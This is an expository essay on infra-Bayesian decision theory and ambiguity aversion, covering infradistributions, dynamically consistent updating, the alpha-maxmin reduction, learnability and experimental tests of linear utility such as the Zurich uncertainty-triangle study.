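The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, regards the case where none does as the most realistic, because describing the real world would take so much computation. The assumption is especially doubtful when the environment contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against every member of the class may itself lie outside it. If both players use such a strategy, neither has a hypothesis that describes the other.

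An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can correctly describe part of an environment and leave the rest unspecified. Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest come from a process too complex to model. One of its hypotheses can be the set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0. The agent can learn this regularity and bet on it without modelling the other bits.

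When the agent also acts, a hypothesis assigns each policy a credal set over possible histories. A policy is a plan for what to do after every series of observations. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy compares the maxmin rule to imagining an adversary who chooses a distribution from the set.

### Crisp and general infradistributions

In the simplest case, which Kosoy and Appel call crisp, an infradistribution is a credal set. Let a payoff function f give the agent's utility in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of f, written h(f), is its lowest expected value over the set.

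A general infradistribution is a set of affine measures. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe an affine measure as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset c, neither of them negative. It gives f the value

λ · (expected value of f under μ) + c,

and h(f) is the lowest such value in the set. The set must be closed and convex and meet some technical conditions. It must also give a payoff of 0 in every state the value 0, and a payoff of 1 in every state the value 1. Crisp infradistributions are the case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

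Two different sets of affine measures can give every payoff function the same value, in which case Kosoy and Appel treat them as the same infradistribution. They prove that infradistributions correspond one to one with functions h that are concave, monotonic and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

Some of the rules for ambiguity-averse agents fit this form. If every scale is 1 and the offset of each distribution is its penalty, h is a variational rule. If every offset is 0 and the scales vary, h is the rule of Chateauneuf and Faro, which divides expected utilities by degrees of confidence. General infradistributions can therefore violate certainty independence, which crisp ones always satisfy.

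The difference affects how much an agent bets. Suppose an agent has 0.2, which is the price of a full bet on black from Ellsberg's urn, and may spend any part of it on the bet. Kosoy points out that a crisp agent whose utility is linear in money can always do best by betting everything or nothing, because the value of the bet is proportional to the stake. The variational agent with penalty 1.5 · (b − 1/3)², where b is the probability of black, values keeping all its money at 0.2 and spending it all at 0.167. It does best by spending 40% of its money, which it values at 0.227.

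### Linear in beliefs, concave in payoffs

To mix two infradistributions with weights x and 1 − x, the agent averages every affine measure in one with every affine measure in the other. For crisp infradistributions this is the set mixture. In the general case too, the value of any payoff function under the mixture is the weighted average

x · h₁(f) + (1 − x) · h₂(f).

For example, suppose one hypothesis about the urn allows every b from 0 to 2/3, and another requires at least 36 black balls, so b is at least 0.4. A bet on black is worth 0 under the first and 0.4 under the second. If each has a prior weight of 1/2, b ranges from 0.2 to 2/3 in the mixture, and the bet is worth 0.2.

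For a fixed policy, the agent's value is a linear utility over its beliefs, so independence holds. Set mixing suits a prior over hypotheses because the prior works like a coin toss that selects a hypothesis, and the adversary can then choose any distribution that hypothesis allows, like an opponent who fills an urn after seeing how a coin landed.

Independence also answers the common objection that a worst-case reasoner can do nothing useful because it takes every disaster seriously. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to a hypothesis under which a meteor may destroy everything, whatever the agent does. This hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect how the agent ranks them.

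One commenter replied that some actions might keep a little value even then, such as saying goodbye to one's family. Suppose working as usual is worth 0.8 if there is no meteor and 0 if there is one, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 either way. If the agent gives the meteor a weight of 0.05, working is worth 0.76, so it works. But if it puts both possibilities into a single hypothesis without weights, which Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture, working is worth 0, so it says goodbye. An infra-Bayesian agent's caution thus depends heavily on which possibilities it weights and which it combines without weights.

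For fixed beliefs, the value is concave in the payoffs instead of linear, because a statewise mixture can be a hedge, as with the bets on black and yellow. An infradistribution is linear in payoffs only if it is equivalent to a single probability distribution, so an infra-Bayesian agent satisfies statewise independence only if it is Bayesian. With the full credal set for the urn, the agent also violates the sure-thing principle.

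### An update that remembers the other branches

A maxmin agent that updates each distribution by Bayes' rule may abandon its plans. Kosoy and Appel avoid this with the offsets. After an observation, the agent removes the ruled-out states from each affine measure and adds to the offset the expected payoff those states would have contributed. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that the constants 0 and 1 again have the values 0 and 1.

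The agent with the full credal set learns that the ball is not yellow and must bet on red or black. For each b, the updated measure has weight 1/3 on red and b on black. If yellow would have paid 1, the offset is 2/3 − b. A bet on black is then worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 for every b. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which can be as low as 1/3. If yellow would have paid 0, there is no offset, and the agent multiplies all values by 3 so that the constant 1 has value 1.

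| Payoff if the ball had been yellow | Value of red after the update | Value of black after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases the agent makes the bet it would have planned before the draw. The update rule is dynamically consistent in general, so the agent has no reason to avoid free information. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Kosoy sees the new contribution as combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that learn from rewards.

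This consistency requires the agent to give up consequentialism. The two rows of the table describe the same evidence and available bets, but the agent chooses differently because of a payoff it can no longer receive. To update, the agent must know its utility function and what it would have done on the other branches. A Bayesian can update without knowing either, because the expected payoff from those branches adds the same constant to every option.

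The weights of the hypotheses also depend on the lost payoffs, so they no longer measure only how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by how much the value under that hypothesis would rise if the current branch paid 1 instead of 0. In the earlier example, the two hypotheses start with equal weights, and the second requires at least 36 black balls. If yellow would have paid 0, the increases are 1/3 and 0.733, and the second hypothesis's weight rises to about 0.69. If yellow would have paid 1, both increases are 1 and the weights stay equal.

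One reader asked why the agent should defer to its earlier self. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, and that performance guarantees for learning algorithms are stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. This is a good reason for a designer who wants such guarantees, but it is less likely to persuade someone who already thinks a hedge stops mattering once the outcome it guarded against has been ruled out.

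### Reducing the alpha-maxmin rule to the maxmin rule

The alpha-maxmin rule is also linear for set mixtures, so independence gives no reason to prefer the maxmin rule. Kosoy has shown that, for any single decision, a maxmin agent with a different credal set can make the same choice as an alpha-maxmin agent.

Let Θ be the agent's credal set, a\* the act with the highest alpha-maxmin score on the menu, and μ\* a distribution in Θ that gives a\* its highest expected utility. Form a new set by mixing every member of Θ, with weight alpha, with μ\*, with weight 1 − alpha. On the new set, the lowest expected utility of any act a is

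alpha · (lowest expected utility of a over Θ) + (1 − alpha) · (expected utility of a under μ\*).

The last term uses μ\* where the alpha-maxmin score uses the best distribution for a, so a's maxmin value on the new set is never above its alpha-maxmin score. For a\* the two are equal. Since no act has a higher score than a\*, no act has a higher maxmin value on the new set, so the maxmin agent can choose a\*. Any other act it could choose must also have the top alpha-maxmin score.

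The new set depends on the menu. Suppose alpha is 1/4 and the agent has the full credal set for the urn. It then values bets on black and yellow at 1/2 each and a bet on red at 1/3.

| Menu | Choice | Probability of black under μ\* | New range for the probability of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, black | black | 2/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| red, yellow | yellow | 0 | 0 to 1/6 |

No single credal set works for both menus, because a maxmin agent prefers black to red only if b is above 1/3 throughout the set, and yellow to red only if b is below 1/3 throughout the set. The set also depends on the utility function. If the prize on the first menu were a penalty of 1, the agent would still choose black, but the reason would be that there might be no black balls. The new range for b would be 0 to 1/6.

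Kosoy concludes that, to a first approximation, we don't need to study alpha-maxmin agents separately. The qualification is that the prior changes. If an agent's original prior favours simple hypotheses, the altered prior does too, provided the utility function is also simple and alpha is not too small. With a complicated utility function the altered prior is biased, and at alpha = 0 each set shrinks to a single distribution, as in ordinary Bayesianism. Kosoy says the minimax regret rule, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best option, also reduces to maxmin if hypotheses are allowed to depend on the utility function.

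These reductions reproduce choices from one menu at a time, just as a Bayesian can copy a maxmin agent's choice from a given menu by using a least favourable prior for that menu. The rules can still rank acts differently, and someone who thinks beliefs should not depend on desires will not accept the altered set as a belief.

### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy's other test concerns agents that face a long series of choices. Suppose a decision rule scores each policy under each hypothesis. A class of hypotheses is learnable under the rule if there is a policy for each degree of patience (how much the agent cares about the distant future) such that, as patience increases, the policies' scores approach the best possible score under every hypothesis in the class. The same policies must work whichever hypothesis is true.

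No rule can make every class learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first move leads irrevocably to Heaven or to Hell. The move that leads to Heaven in one leads to Hell in the other, so no policy does well in both. Kosoy therefore asks whether a rule can learn natural classes without such traps. The maxmin rule can learn, for example, the class of all finite-state hypotheses in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

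According to Kosoy, alpha-maxmin rules pass this test for every alpha. The sum of two worst-case values with different rewards generally fails. In a small example of this failure, an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, each of which always gives one kind of fruit. Its score is the lowest expected number of apples per round plus the lowest expected number of pears per round.

| Possible environment | Lever A | Lever B | Allowed by |
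|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | apple | pear | both hypotheses |
| all pears | pear | pear | first hypothesis |
| all apples | apple | apple | second hypothesis |

Under the first hypothesis, the best policy is always to pull B, which guarantees a pear and scores 1. Always pulling A scores 0, because it might give no apples and it might give no pears. Under the second hypothesis, the best policy is always to pull A. If the environment is the mixed one, the agent can never tell from its observations which hypothesis is true. If it pulls A a fraction x of the time there, its score is at most 1 − x under the first hypothesis and at most x under the second, so under one of them it falls short of the best score by at least 1/2, however long it plays. A maxmin agent with a single utility that counts apples and pears equally doesn't have this problem, because every policy gives it one piece of fruit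 per round.

The failing rule is one of Dumav and Stinchcombe's linear utilities over sets of lotteries, so it satisfies independence for set mixtures. Learnability therefore excludes some rules that independence allows. If we replace the apples with coin tosses between High and Low, and the pears with Medium, the same argument rules out the agent that put half its weight on a utility of 0.2 for Medium and half on a utility of 0.8.

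Kosoy adds that a worst-case value generally fails when combined with a different rule that never ranks a set below one of its subsets. The best case for another utility function is such a rule. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.75 to the minimum expected utility with Medium at 0.6, and weight 0.25 to the maximum with Medium at 0.2. Lever A gives Medium, and lever B gives a 0.4 chance of High and otherwise Low. The agent prefers A, which it values at 0.5, to B, which it values at 0.4. But if its hypothesis also allows an environment in which both levers only ever give Low, the minimum is 0 for both levers, so only the maximum matters. The agent then prefers B, at 0.1, to A, at 0.05. If the levers do give Medium and the lottery, the agent can never learn from experience whether the other environment was possible.

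The agent with the fruit ranks policies by a standard that counts environments it is not in. This weakens the objection, which a defender of these rules could raise, that the agent gets fruit in every round and falls short only by that standard. The objection is stronger for someone who makes a single decision, since learnability concerns only the long run.

Rules that never rank a set below one of its subsets, including sums of best-case values with different utilities, also seem to be learnable. Kosoy finds them uninteresting because they amount to assuming that nature cooperates. Under the maxmin rule, by contrast, if the truth satisfies one of the hypotheses in a learnable class, a patient agent obtains at least about the value that this hypothesis guarantees.

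Kosoy has left open the question of whether any other continuous decision rule is learnable. If one is, it would allow new generalisations of infra-Bayesianism, and if none is, that would be a new kind of justification for the maxmin rule. Extending that justification to the alpha-maxmin rules would still require the reduction.

### Ambidistributions and recent results

Kosoy has also proposed a broader object, the ambidistribution. A crisp ambidistribution assigns a value to every payoff function so that raising a payoff never lowers the value, multiplying all payoffs by a non-negative number multiplies the value by that number, and adding a constant to all payoffs adds it to the value. The value need not be concave in the payoffs, so the alpha-maxmin rule qualifies for every alpha. Kosoy uses ambidistributions to describe how much power an agent has over a system, including what it controls,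 what follows known odds and what is unpredictable.

Kosoy states, without having written out every proof, that each ambidistribution corresponds to a collection of credal sets, and that its value for f is the minimum expected payoff of f within each set, maximised over the sets, as in Frick and colleagues' formula. With this representation, the reduction to the maxmin rule also covers ambidistributions. The best act on a menu gets its value from one of the credal sets. No other act on the menu can have a higher minimum over that set, because its own value would then exceed the best act's. A maxmin agent with that set can therefore make the same choice, although the set again depends on the menu and the utilities.

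Work published in 2025 and 2026 keeps the maxmin rule and studies how well an agent can learn with it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends a general theory of learning rates to hypotheses that are sets of distributions, though its bounds are somewhat looser than those of the original theory. For newcomers, Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the crisp case first and then the general one.

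Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for small problems whose state doesn't change. In one experiment, two levers give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in the risky world the 0.7 lever also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns weights to the two arrangements of the levers but not to the safe and risky worlds. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the option with the highest expected value. Regret is the expected loss compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

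| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the losses caused by a badly wrong prior but does much worse than the Bayesian agent when the world is usually safe. Its advantage comes from not assigning probabilities to the two kinds of world, so the experiment tests that modelling choice as much as the theory.

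Kosoy and Pathak study how much computation such learning takes. In each round of their game, the learner chooses an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees the outcome. They measure regret against the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis, so a learner facing a lenient adversary can have negative regret. They solve the special case where rewards are linear and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome by linear equations.

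A simple version of their algorithm estimates the set of average outcomes possible for each option. It plays the option whose worst estimated outcome is best, and enlarges the set when the observed average falls outside it. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do under that hypothesis. This version's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. Their main algorithm runs in polynomial time and reduces this to roughly the square root of T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

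## Testing linearity against people's choices

When winning and losing are the only outcomes, an experimenter can test whether a linear utility over belief states describes a person's choices. Every such utility that respects dominance is an alpha-maxmin rule, so the experimenter only has to offer enough ranges of winning chances to see whether one alpha fits all the choices.

### The uncertainty triangle

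In *The uncertainty triangle*, Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2020) plot each range as a point in a right-angled triangle. The point's height is the lowest chance of winning, and its distance from the left is the highest. A sure loss is at the bottom left and a sure win at the top right. Total ambiguity, where the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, is at the bottom right. Options with known chances lie on the sloping side between the sure loss and the sure win.

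Under a linear utility, equally good options lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. If alpha is 0.6, for example, the agent accepts a drop of 0.1 in the lowest chance in return for a rise of 0.15 in the highest. This rate is the same everywhere in the triangle, so the lines are parallel. Independence also implies parallel lines. Mixing two options with a third shortens and moves the segment between them but doesn't turn it, so the agent must rank the ends of parallel segments in the same way.

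The four bets from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* have these positions:

| Bet on | Distance from the left | Height | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | sloping side |
| black | 2/3 | 0 | bottom |
| red or yellow | 1 | 1/3 | right-hand side |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | sloping side |

The move from red to black is 1/3 to the right and 1/3 down, and so is the move from black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Someone with a linear utility who prefers red to black must therefore also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. A Bayesian who thinks that the urn has fewer black balls than yellow ones prefers red to black, but also prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow. This Bayesian satisfies independence for acts but has no linear utility over these belief states, which treat black and yellow alike.

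Ellsberg's bets supply only one pair of parallel segments, so they cannot show whether a person's lines are straight and parallel in the rest of the triangle.

### Burghart, Epper and Fehr's experiment

In July 2014, Burghart and colleagues had 203 people in Zurich make 25 choices each, from six options at a time. Every option paid either 60 or 20 Swiss francs. One of the six gave a known chance of 60 francs, while the other five gave only a minimum chance of each amount and left the rest of the probability unassigned. Each set of six options lay on a straight line in the triangle, and the 25 lines differed in slope and position.

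Every option paid according to the number on a ball drawn from the same urn of 100 balls. For an option that guaranteed at least a 40% chance of 20 francs and at least a 40% chance of 60 francs, with the other 20% unassigned, balls numbered 1 to 40 paid 20 francs and balls numbered 61 to 100 paid 60. Balls numbered 41 to 60 paid 60 francs if they were even and 20 if they were odd, and nobody knew how many were even. Students and staff had numbered the balls in pairs, choosing for instance between two 7s, two 8s and one of each, and had sealed them in envelopes. The participants knew that the experimenters had not seen the contents, so they had less reason to suspect that the urn was rigged.

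The first test was whether a person's choices could come from any complete, transitive, continuous and monotone ranking. Burghart and colleagues counted the largest number of each person's 25 choices that could fit a single such ranking. That number was at least 21 for 198 people (98%), but for fewer than 5% of 5,000 simulated random choosers.

The second test was for linearity. On a line from a known chance of 0.5 to total ambiguity, the lowest chance falls by 0.5 and the highest rises by 0.5, so a linear agent takes the known chance if alpha is above 1/2. On a line from a known chance of 0.7 to the range from 0.1 to 1, the lowest chance falls by 0.6 and the highest rises by 0.3, so the agent takes the known chance if alpha is above 1/3. An agent with alpha 0.4 therefore chooses total ambiguity on the first line and the known chance on the second. It must also choose the same way on any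 two parallel lines in the triangle.

For 120 participants (59%), at least 20 of the 25 choices fitted this pattern. Fewer than 4% of simulated people who picked one end of each line at random met this standard. It is fairly lenient, since it allows up to five choices that conflict with linearity. Only 33 participants fitted the pattern in all 25 choices, according to the 2014 working paper *A “Risky” Perspective on Uncertainty*.

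Burghart and colleagues then estimated how many types of people were among the 120, without defining the types in advance. The last two columns below show what total ambiguity and Ellsberg's bet on black are worth to each type, given its alpha. The bet on red is worth 0.333 to everyone.

| Type | Share of the 120 | Alpha | Value of total ambiguity | Value of the bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
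| averse to ambiguity | 48% | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.278 |
| nearly neutral | 30% | 0.517 | 0.483 | 0.322 |
| ambiguity seeking | 22% | 0.395 | 0.605 | 0.403 |

The averse group makes Ellsberg's choices but is nowhere near the maxmin rule, where alpha is 1.

### The participants without a linear utility

At least 78 of the other 83 participants passed the first test, so random answering does not explain most of their choices. They also rarely chose from the middle of a line, which suggests that their indifference lines were roughly straight. By contrast, an agent that values a range at its midpoint minus 0.15 times the cube of its width would often choose from the middle. For example, on a line from a known chance of 0.4 to total ambiguity, its best choice is a range about 0.47 wide.

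The slope varied, with these participants becoming more averse to ambiguity, or less fond of it, as the good outcome became more likely. Burghart and colleagues estimate that 62% of them liked ambiguity when 60 francs was unlikely, were neutral in the middle and disliked it when 60 francs was likely. The other 38% liked ambiguity at low and middling chances and were about neutral at high ones.

The working paper used a different formula for how alpha changes and estimated, from the same choices, that 57% of the 83 people were averse at every chance of winning. In both analyses, aversion rises with the chance of winning, but the estimated average aversion depends on the model.

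The working paper gives a medical example of such an attitude. A patient with a 90% chance of recovery may prefer a conventional treatment that adds five percentage points to that chance over a new one whose effects are unknown and might be harmful. A patient with only a 5% chance may prefer the new treatment because it offers some hope of a large improvement. Burghart and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and co-authors (2011), in which people were less willing to bet on an unknown urn than on a known one when the chance of winning was above one half, but not when it was small.

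No linear utility can reproduce this with two fixed prizes. Dumav and Stinchcombe give linear utilities under which aversion varies with which outcomes are possible, but not with how likely they are.

The experiment used only two prizes, so it could not test everything that linear theories assume. With two prizes, everyone who prefers a higher chance of the better one ranks known lotteries in the same order, so violations of independence like those in Allais's problems do not show up. Machina's reflection example also needs three prizes. Burghart and colleagues suggest asking people about total ambiguity among three prizes. A neutral alpha-maxmin agent finds this as good as an even chance of the best and the worst, while under many other theories it is as good as a 1/3 chance of each prize. If the best, middle and worst prizes have utilities 1, 0.2 and 0, its value is 0.5 for the alpha-maxmin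 agent and 0.4 under the other theories.

### How common ambiguity aversion is

Experiments with other tasks have found smaller shares of people averse to ambiguity. In the experiment of David Ahn and three co-authors (2014), participants divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states. Only one state had a known probability, 1/3. Burghart and colleagues report that 10% of those participants were averse to ambiguity, compared with 29% in Zurich who were averse at a constant rate. Dale Stahl (2014) found that about 12% were averse, but more than 60% of Stahl's participants chose as if the task had confused them.

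Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion*, measured the strength of the attitude by changing the share of red balls in Ellsberg's urn. They looked for the share r₁ at which a person is indifferent between red and black, and the share r₂ at which the person is indifferent between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow. The sure-thing principle requires r₁ = r₂. For an alpha-maxmin agent, the bet on black is worth (1 − alpha)(1 − r₁) and red-or-yellow is worth alpha · r₂ + (1 − alpha), so

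r₁ = (1 − alpha)/(2 − alpha) and r₂ = alpha/(1 + alpha).

Both shares are 1/3 when alpha is 1/2. When alpha is 0.583, the estimate for the averse group in Zurich, they are 0.294 and 0.368. Because alpha determines both shares, one can be predicted from the other, which makes this a sharper test of linearity than Ellsberg's original choices.

The principle of insufficient reason, which treats black and yellow as equally likely, predicted choices best, contrary to what Voorhoeve et al. had expected. For these bets, the principle is the same as a linear utility with alpha 1/2.

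### The sure-thing principle on unambiguous events

Jaffray and Wakker's weak sure-thing principle covers only unambiguous events, and the evidence on it is mixed. Jaffray and Wakker report that experimental data published by Michèle Cohen and Jaffray in 1988 suggest that people obey the principle. To explain Ellsberg's choices, Cohen and Jaffray proposed that people follow Savage's principle where events have known probabilities and depart from it only where they don't.

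The choices of the 83 participants in Zurich are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Suppose one option wins if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is black, and another wins if the ball is not red and a fair coin lands heads. Both lose on red. Red has a known probability, so the principle would require the same ranking if both options won on red instead. Suppose also that a person's alpha is 0.4 when winning is unlikely and 0.6 when it is likely.

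| Payoff on red | Value of winning on black | Value of winning on heads if not red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.667 |

This person switches from the ambiguous option to the known one. In the triangle, changing the payoff on red moves both options the same distance parallel to the sloping side, so anyone whose indifference lines change slope in that direction can reverse a preference. The estimated attitudes of the larger group among the 83 people would lead them to violate the principle if they judged acts only by their ranges of winning chances.

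Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, tested in another way whether violations depend on ambiguity. Their participants bet repeatedly on draws from an urn with unknown proportions. One group saw the colour of the ball after each bet, so it could gradually learn the proportions, while the control group wasn't shown the colours. If ambiguity caused the violations, learning should have reduced them, but it didn't. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that this counts against theories that reduce to expected utility once the ambiguity is gone. Theories with linear utility over belief states are of that kind.

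### Do people hedge by randomising?

Many theories of ambiguity aversion predict that people will value a coin toss that removes ambiguity. An experimenter could test this with Monet and Vergopoulos's two-colour urn by offering a bet in which a coin toss selects the winning colour. Someone who recognises and values the hedge will find this bet as good as a bet on the coin alone, while someone who considers heads and tails separately will find it as good as a bet on the urn alone.

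Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler, in *Attitudes toward Uncertainty and Randomization* (2011), found no positive association between aversion to ambiguity and a preference for randomising. Some ambiguity-averse participants seemed to dislike randomising. This is some evidence against the maxmin rule with statewise mixtures.

Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, studied a hedge that experimenters may create by accident. Experimenters often ask several questions and pay out on one chosen at random. Suppose the first question offers a choice between a bet on black from Ellsberg's urn and a sure 0.3, the second offers a choice between a bet on yellow and a sure 0.3, and a fair coin toss determines which question counts. A maxmin agent that considers each question separately takes the sure 0.3 both times. If it considers the questions together,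 it takes both bets, because they hedge each other, and so it looks neutral towards ambiguity.

Baillon, Halevy and Li's results suggest that neither statewise mixing nor set mixing describes everyone. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants seem to have combined their choices into a single problem, which corresponds to statewise mixing, and the other half seem to have kept them separate, which corresponds to set mixing.

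The Zurich design avoids this problem. Unassigned balls always paid 60 francs if they were even, so for every option the worst case was an urn with only odd balls and the best case was an urn with only even balls. No combination of answers could therefore provide a hedge, and an alpha-maxmin agent would choose the same way whether or not it combined the questions.

### Describing choices and judging them

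Tests of linearity also assume that people have the belief states that the experimenter attributes to them. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* reports an experiment with 708 people, representative of the US population, in which this matters. It uses bets on two balls. If someone draws two balls with replacement from an urn in which a fraction p are red and the rest black, they match in colour with probability

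p² + (1 − p)²,

which is at least 1/2 for every p. A bet on a match can therefore be ambiguous and still beat a known chance slightly below 1/2 in every case. In the experiment, 55% of participants preferred a known chance to an ambiguous bet that always had a higher chance of winning.

No alpha-maxmin rule allows this choice if the person has worked out the range correctly. The minimum chances were on the screen in Zurich, but participants had to derive them with two balls, so they may have ranked the belief states sensibly but assigned the wrong state to the bet. The study instead attributes most of the effect to a dislike of ambiguity for its own sake. If that is right, a linear utility fails for these people in a more basic way than for the 83, because they violate dominance as well as independence.

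Results like these can show how well a linear utility predicts a group's choices and where the predictions fail, but not whether rationality requires independence. People who violate independence are making a mistake if rationality requires it, however many of them there are. If rationality doesn't require it, the 120 participants in Zurich who roughly satisfied it have one reasonable attitude among several.

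Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine a famous case of this kind. Savage's first choices in Allais's problems contradicted his own theory, but he then convinced himself that they were mistaken. Those first choices are evidence against expected utility as a description of how Savage chose. Whether he was right to change them depends on the quality of his reasoning. An experimenter could ask other people to reconsider in the same way to learn which axioms they accept on reflection. But reflection does not lead everyone to the same conclusion, since Ellsberg thought just as carefully about the sure-thing principle and still rejected it.
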